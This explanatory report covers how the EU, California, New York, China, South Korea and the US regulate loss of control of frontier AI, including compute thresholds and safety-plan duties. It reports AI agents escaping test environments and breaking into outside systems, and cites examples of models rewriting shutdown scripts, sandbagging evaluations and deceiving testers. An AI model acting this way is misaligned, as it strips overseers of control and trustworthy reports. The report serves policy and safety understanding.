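# Government rules against loss of control of advanced AI: what they require of developers

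## What loss of control means and which governments have rules on it

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility for decades, but governments took it up only recently. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) listed an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the extreme risks of AI, alongside large-scale social harm and malicious use. Four months later, a Chinese standards committee included a loss-of-control scenario in an official framework. In 2025, the European Union and California wrote the risk into texts with legal effect. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same class of models, and South Korea has a general AI statute with safety duties for the largest systems.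 The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

Most of these rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and translating, whereas older systems did only one. Legislators usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because the developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide what counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities.

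Many frontier models now work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools, software or other systems. An agent repairing a program opens the files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, often without anyone approving the steps in between. If an agent ignores an instruction, it may alter a real computer system rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

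Developers also run models inside the company (internal use), either before a public release or without ever releasing them. A rule that applies only from the release date does not cover anything an agent does on the developer's own machines before then.

Some of the most serious loss-of-control scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. But a model of ordinary ability could also escape its operators' control if it had broad access to computers and nobody was monitoring it.

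### A broken instruction and a lasting loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) at the British government's AI Security Institute. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes both cases. The systems did things their operators had not permitted, and OpenAI's agents harmed a third party, but neither case was a lasting loss of human control. OpenAI could still stop its agents and moved to contain them once it knew what they had done.

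*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing and worked from the everyday word, *shikong*. It gives the word two dimensions. The first is that a person or machine no longer operates by set rules or by people's wishes, and the second is that people lose their command over it. An agent that breaks a rule during one task shows the first dimension but not the second.

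The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. An off switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to press it, and during the Hugging Face intrusion OpenAI did not yet know. The word "reliably" in the definition also matters. If agents regularly slip their limits and people catch them each time but late, people can still stop any one agent, but it is doubtful that they can still direct agents reliably. Single incidents are therefore evidence about the larger risk, even though no single incident amounts to loss of control.

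China's newest official text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from the standards committee TC260, lists misbehaving models and loss of control over AI as separate risks. Models that depart from expected behaviour come under "inherent" risks, which are defects of the technology itself. Examples include models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide what they can do, or refuse a user's instructions. A box describes cases, taken from industry reports rather than the committee's own tests, in which models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The possibility that AI as a whole might leave human control comes under "derivative" risks, which also cover effects on society, culture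 and the environment.

The same framework nevertheless uses *shikong* at both levels, for an agent whose behaviour is out of control and for a single malfunctioning robot in a fleet. In an English translation of such a passage, "loss of control" may mean only that one robot has malfunctioned.

### How the EU and California word the risk

The European definition of loss of control is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code to spell out part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute. The Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that such models can spread through the many products built on them. It mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves only in a recital,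 one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. The Code gives them their own category, loss of control, which covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its central term is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical,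 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The phrase "loss of control" appears in the law's list of incidents that developers must report, but the law does not define it.

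Suppose a model copies its parameters to a rented server and keeps running there, but has not yet harmed anyone. Under the Code, a provider clearly has to assess the likelihood of this kind of event, because it can no longer switch that copy off. Under SB 53, the escape alone is not enough, and the developer must also judge whether it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or very large damage in one incident. Most people who take the risk seriously would say it could, but a developer could argue the opposite without misreading the statute.

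The single-incident condition also excludes gradual loss of control, in which no single event kills or ruins anyone but people hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back. The Code's wording could more easily cover this, but it too refers to losing control over "a model", which fits one system escaping control better than many systems across the economy that each follow instructions.

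### China's three frameworks

TC260 (the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. It released version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from the European standards expert stationed in China. The framework described a loss-of-control scenario more than it defined the term. In The Straits Times' summary, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control.

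Version 2.0, of September 2025, added a description of how control might be lost. AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The committee also added a principle of governance, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert's explanation, later posted on the Cyberspace Administration's website, said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote its requirement that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the treatment of extreme risks among the most important changes from the first version.

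TC260 presented version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice by the state news agency Xinhua. In a new warning in the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. In 2024 the committee had placed the danger in the future, but it now describes the acceleration as visible, while leaving open where it leads. The preface offers no measurements for this claim, so it is better evidence of official concern than of how fast AI is improving itself.

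The principle from 2025 has been expanded. It now specifically mentions agents whose behaviour runs out of control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words about human control at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. In October the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems in their own guidelines, as the US broadcaster VOA reported. Those guidelines set a direction and leave government agencies to work out standards, enforcement and companies' responsibilities.

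Outside observers disagree about how much such documents matter. One reason for doubt is that they might be written for foreign audiences, since the first two versions came out with official English translations. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. They point out that TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and that the first version had quickly led to domestic standards. Version 3.0 appeared at the same event, which fits their reading. But they also caution that China's binding AI rules have so far mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, and that loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0.

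### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must instead write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. The order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Older regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording.

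For now, the new name means the same as the old one, because the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. That definition covers a "machine-based system" that works towards goals set by people and predicts, recommends or decides things that affect a real or virtual environment, so it includes film recommenders as well as frontier models. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* quotes the White House's stated reason for the change, which is that the technology has gone beyond "simply imitating or automating human intelligence".

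A US document with "Super Intelligence" in its title therefore may not be about superintelligence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on the day of the renaming, covers controls and audits for frontier models. VOA now also uses the term when reporting on other countries, describing China's October guidelines as measures to keep "super intelligence" controllable. Some members of Congress still use the older meaning. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence as one particular type of AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

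The meaning could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", including a judgement on whether the new definition should modify, widen or replace the existing definition of AI. No public text had appeared by the end of November. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require publication, so the White House may well have received a draft. On 29 November Bloomberg reported Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory, and did not mention a new definition. The article, which The Straits Times ran as *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), adds that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech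 challenge in court.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition. A change could make every federal law that relies on the definition cover more or fewer systems. SB 53 and the other state laws would keep their own definitions unless Congress also overrode them.

### How far each text binds a developer

The EU AI Act, the three US state laws and South Korea's AI Basic Act are statutes, so they bind everyone they cover, and a developer that breaks one faces any penalties the legislature has set. The Korean act sets risk-management duties for systems above a compute threshold but does not treat loss of control as a separate category.

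The EU Code of Practice works differently because it is tied to a statute, the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties on systemic risk apply whether or not a provider signs. A provider that signs and follows the Code can rely on it to show the Commission that it meets those duties, at least until the EU adopts formal standards for the purpose. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

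Official guidance and technical standards carry a government's authority, but a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. TC260's frameworks are guidance of this kind. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which American companies may use or ignore, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 only four months after releasing it, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect within another nine months. Sheehan and Singer describe no comparable standard on loss of control. The guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued in May 2026 are more concrete, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The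 Straits Times describes them as requiring developers to be able to detect and block improper agent behaviour. But they are still guidelines, and their effect on a company depends on how regulators follow them up.

The White House Accord is a voluntary pledge signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and it specifies no penalty for breaking it. The law firm Arnold & Porter sees indirect routes to liability. Regulators or private parties could sue over deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misled investors about its conduct. Courts might in time also treat the pledge as the measure of reasonable care, even for firms that never signed it. These are the firm's forecasts about a text that is a few weeks old, and no court has yet tested them.

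The US order of June 2026 falls between these types. It requires federal agencies to design a scheme for examining frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, and Trump ruled out reading that part of the order as authority for a licensing requirement. The order doesn't mention loss of control. It covers the damage that people could do with a model's hacking abilities, and any contribution to controlling the models themselves is incidental. Congress would have to pass an act to make any of this federal law, and it was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

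| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Force for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024 | Statute | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts, for the European Commission | 10 July 2025 | Code that helps to show compliance | In use |
| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | Statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
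| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Statute | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Statute | Enacted; includes safety audits |
| Executive Order 14409 | US president | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary scheme; the order binds agencies only | In force |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US president and six companies | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Signed; no specified penalties |
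| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, China | 14 September 2026 | Official guidance | Current version |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Cyberspace Administration of China and other bodies | May 2026 | Official guidance | Issued |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Passed December 2024 | Statute | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The United Kingdom is not in the table because it has no frontier AI statute, though its AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

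## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Under most of these laws, a developer can work out before its model exists whether it will have duties. To do so, it needs to estimate the model's training compute and, in the United States, know its own revenue for the previous year. Its duties can also depend on where it does business, whether it releases the model, and what others later do to the model, though the laws are less exact on these points.

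| Law | Compute line | What brings the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, under the Commission's guidelines | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
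| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | No separate revenue test |

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. The Korean decree adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely it affects people's lives and rights. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same class of models.

### Training compute

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

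The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines and helps to identify general-purpose models of any kind. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats the guidelines' example of a speech transcription model, which may pass 10^23 FLOP and produce text but is not general-purpose if it can do only that narrow job well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently can expect a dispute.

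A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider expects that it will. The two weeks can start while the model is still in training.

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

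A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This passes the EU line but not California's. A model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens passes both:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the developer should count only those. If the second model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the first estimate. That would be well below the American threshold, even though the model's published size and training data would be the same.

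The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring program rewards the better ones. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, even in attempts the developer discards, and no fixed dataset shows how many tokens the model generated. The developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that could each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

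Developers must include later training in a model's compute total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the law's text also names reinforcement learning. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model released at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore cross California's threshold through later updates.

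### Revenue

In California and New York, any company that trains a model above the compute line is a "frontier developer" and has some duties, such as publishing a transparency report. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also write and publish a safety plan. Revenue from any business counts, including that of affiliates. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person who, "directly or indirectly", controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if a large software company owns it, but not if that company holds only a minority stake without control.

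New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It excluded accredited colleges engaged in academic research. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as a narrowing of the law.

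The change favours companies with plenty of investment but little revenue. Suppose a laboratory raises several billion dollars, spends $300 million on training a model and uses it only for its own research. The old test would have counted it as a large developer. Under the new one, it avoids the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, even if its model is as capable as any on the market. Revenue is a poor measure of whether a company's model could escape control, though it is a fair measure of whether the company can afford to comply. The EU threshold has no revenue test, so the same laboratory would have systemic-risk duties as soon as it put the model on the European market.

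### Place of business and internal use

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer can avoid being covered by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU. Otherwise, it remains responsible for the model even when another company builds it into a product, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*.

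California's definition covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes it, and does not specify a location. The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law firm Wiley quotes it in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this geographic limit may help the law withstand legal challenges.

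Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. That description would exclude a Manhattan laboratory that trained a model but never released it, although the words "developed" and "operating" seem to include it.

SB 53 is the clearest on internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The EU AI Act is less clear. Its duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market, and one of its recitals exempts models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the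 same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a provider sells one version of a model and keeps a stronger one for itself, it could argue that the stronger one is exempt, and the Commission could reply that the duties still apply because the model poses systemic risk.

### When someone else changes the model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains such a model further counts as a new provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change is presumed significant when the new training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third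 of 10^23 FLOP for other models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who passes this threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. For other general-purpose models, the new provider has to document only its own changes. The test does not apply to the original developer, whose later training adds to its own total.

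Few modifications will use close to a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example above, which needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. Someone who wanted to weaken the model's safety behaviour might train it on far fewer. A billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that the one-third test is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had changed a model's risk significantly. A company planning a modification cannot know in advance whether the Commission would do so.

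According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. The firm's list does not include fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is covered. California's law is also unclear on this, because it adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute a developer uses to change "a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a company becomes a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model, or that only the original model's developer adds the two together.

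### Grading applications in China

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* calls for grading risks by an AI system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matching safety measures to the grade. It sets no compute threshold. TC260 gives the details in an appendix. The South Korean news site OhmyNews describes a five-level scale, with more specific rules for each industry to follow. The idea dates from the 2025 version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*; the first version mentioned grading AI systems but had no scheme for grading risks.

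A draft national standard that TC260 released on 15 July 2026 shows how a company might do this. China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) describes two steps. The company first classifies an application by its setting, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and its capability and autonomy. It then grades the application by how likely harm is and how severe it would be, using five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The strictest applicable standard determines the overall level.

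Under such a scheme, one model can have several grades. It might be graded low as a writing assistant, while an agent that uses it to run part of a power station could be graded major. This catches a danger that a compute threshold misses, since a modest model with wide access to machinery can do a lot of damage. But the draft grades applications, so it is much less useful when a developer is testing a powerful model internally and has not yet decided how the model will be used.

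The grades do not bind companies by themselves. National standards of this type are usually recommendations, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, and state-owned enterprises may include them in tenders. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, suggests that regulators may use the framework in the same way when they oversee AI products.

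South Korea's AI Basic Act combines the two approaches. It sets a compute threshold and also regulates "high-impact" AI in ten fields, including energy, health care, hiring and lending. According to OhmyNews, companies have so far asked the government only about ten times to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

### Classified tests in the United States

Under the executive order of June 2026, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on its results on the National Security Agency's classified cyber benchmarks. The test is therefore how good the model is at breaking into computers, rather than how large it is.

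A developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered, because the benchmarks are secret and can only be run once the model exists. Secrecy stops companies from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it equally to every company. Hacking skill would help a model escape, but a model that was good at deceiving its overseers and mediocre at hacking could fall outside the definition. Government testing under the order is voluntary, so whether a model is covered has limited consequences for its developer for now.

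### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical, since the developer can calculate the figure in advance and support it with bills and chip records. Training at this scale is also expensive, so most small companies and universities fall below the threshold and need no special exemption. A compute threshold is also useful for addressing loss of control, because a model that hid its abilities during tests, like those in TC260's examples, might fall below a capability threshold but could not change how much compute its developer had used.

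The weakness of a compute threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If training became three times as efficient every year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A model with that ability would still be just over the EU threshold but far below the American one. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are by then ordinary.

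Legislators foresaw this and provided ways to adjust. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament, and it can exempt or designate individual models in the meantime. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The EU arrangement suits a fast-moving technology better, provided that the Commission finds out about dangerous models below the threshold, which developers have no duty to report to it.

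Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the problem worse because the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, whereas SB 53 does not mention them. New York's amended definition, as described by Wiley, follows California's and relies on the 10^26 compute threshold. New York thus dropped the most specific provision on distillation in any of these laws. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which includes some of the compute used in distillation, but its recital does not mention the much larger amount used to train the original model.

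A threshold may identify the right developer but still not help with copies of a model whose weights are public. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. A large developer that publishes such a model's weights therefore keeps its obligations for a model it can no longer recall. TC260 lists the same difficulty among the risks of open-source models, since users can remove the safety mechanisms and developers cannot repair every copy.

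The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 that sets three levels for releasing a model's weights, based on how its capabilities compare with those of other models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek may publish the weights of any model that is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. If a model matches or exceeds that one but is still behind the world's best, its release requires a risk analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and testing without its guardrails. If a model reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek must keep its weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

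Such a scale adjusts automatically as models improve, unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. But it measures a model against its rivals rather than against a fixed level of danger. Once another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model may fall to the lowest level, where DeepSeek can publish the weights, even though the rival's release does not make DeepSeek's model any safer.

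## Writing the safety plan and deciding whether to go ahead

If a law covers a developer's model, the developer has to write a plan for finding and reducing severe risks. California calls this plan a "frontier AI framework", and the EU Code of Practice calls it a "Safety and Security Framework". The plan sets out the developer's methods for all its frontier models. For each model it releases, the developer also writes a report on the results of applying them.

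The AI Act contains little detail on either document. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the relevant article requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code turns these duties into procedures, and in CSET's view it sets a standard "far beyond current industry practices".

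### The EU sequence

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete four steps before placing a model on the market.

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider compiles a list of systemic risks that its model could create. It must also include four that the Code specifies for every signatory: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A provider that finds loss of control far-fetched still has to assess it. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. One might begin with a model that helps to write its own training software and end with a successor that nobody can correct.
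2. **Analyse them.** The provider gathers research, forecasts and records of past incidents, tests the model, and works out the paths from a capability to a harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number, but the Code also accepts a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Many providers will probably choose words for loss of control, because they have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.
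3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The provider compares the results with criteria that it has already written into its plan.
4. **Reduce any risk that is not acceptable.** The provider adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

The provider must also run lighter tests during development. In its plan, it must name the points that trigger these tests, such as a stage of training or a rise in compute, and explain why it chose those points.

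A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and must approve its first plan internally within four weeks of that notice. A company that learns this on 1 March therefore has until 12 April at the latest to approve the plan. If it wants to release the model sooner, it must approve the plan at least two weeks before the release. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, access to the full plan within five business days of approving it.

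### Risk tiers and the safety margin

A risk tier is a level of danger that a company defines in advance, usually by what a model can do. The Code requires tiers for loss of control. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. The plan must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates.

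The Code requires companies to define tiers by capabilities and lets them add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. This approach suits weapons risks better than loss of control. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its tendencies are. For loss of control, tendencies matter much more. If two models can both disable their own monitoring but only one ever tries, a tier based only on capabilities would not distinguish between them. A company could defend such a tier as cautious because it doesn't rely on the model behaving well, but the company could not use it to detect that a model had started to misbehave.

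When the company compares a model with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for error. The Code lists three sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of what it can do, and someone (or the model itself) may bypass the safeguards. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, which need only be "appropriate" for the risk.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can't make that judgment, or can foresee that it soon won't be able to, it must reduce the risks before continuing. That includes withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The Code defines "use" to include the company's own use, so the condition also covers a model that runs only on the developer's servers, if the AI Act itself applies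 to such a model.

The Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for these judgements. A company can do this by giving oversight to a board committee and day-to-day responsibility for the risks to executives who run research or products. It must then have another executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. This separation matters most when a release date is close and the head of product would otherwise have to argue against their own launch.

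### The Model Report

Providers must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model they place on the EU market. Its central part justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

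As evidence, the report must also describe the provider's tests and their results, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for the provider to show only flattering examples.

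Several items bear on loss of control in particular:

- how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models;
- how the company intends the model to behave, including how it should rank conflicting instructions;
- the known limits of each safeguard, for instance if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to notice;
- an outline of how the company will develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

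A provider should also tell the AI Office about changes that affect oversight more widely. One example in the Code is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, becoming harder for people to read.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, so it may first see the report on release day. It can give the company up to 15 more business days if the company supplies a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The Code never requires the AI Office to approve a release.

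Companies must update the report if something undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a near miss. They must generally also update it every six months for their most capable models. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before the change reaches the market.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their plans and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

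### California's duty to publish and comply

SB 53 relies much more on publication. A large frontier developer must write a plan, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The statute, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the plan must address:

1. national and international standards and industry best practices;
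2. thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. measures to reduce the risk, depending on the results of the assessments;
4. review of the assessments and measures before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. the use of outside assessors;
6. updates to the plan;
7. protection of unreleased model weights;
8. identification of critical safety incidents and the response to them;
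9. internal governance;
10. catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The last item is the most specific about loss of control. An agent that switched off a logging tool before changing the company's code would be circumventing an oversight mechanism, even if no customer had ever used the agent. The developer must explain how it assesses and manages this risk, but only if the possible harm is large enough to count as catastrophic.

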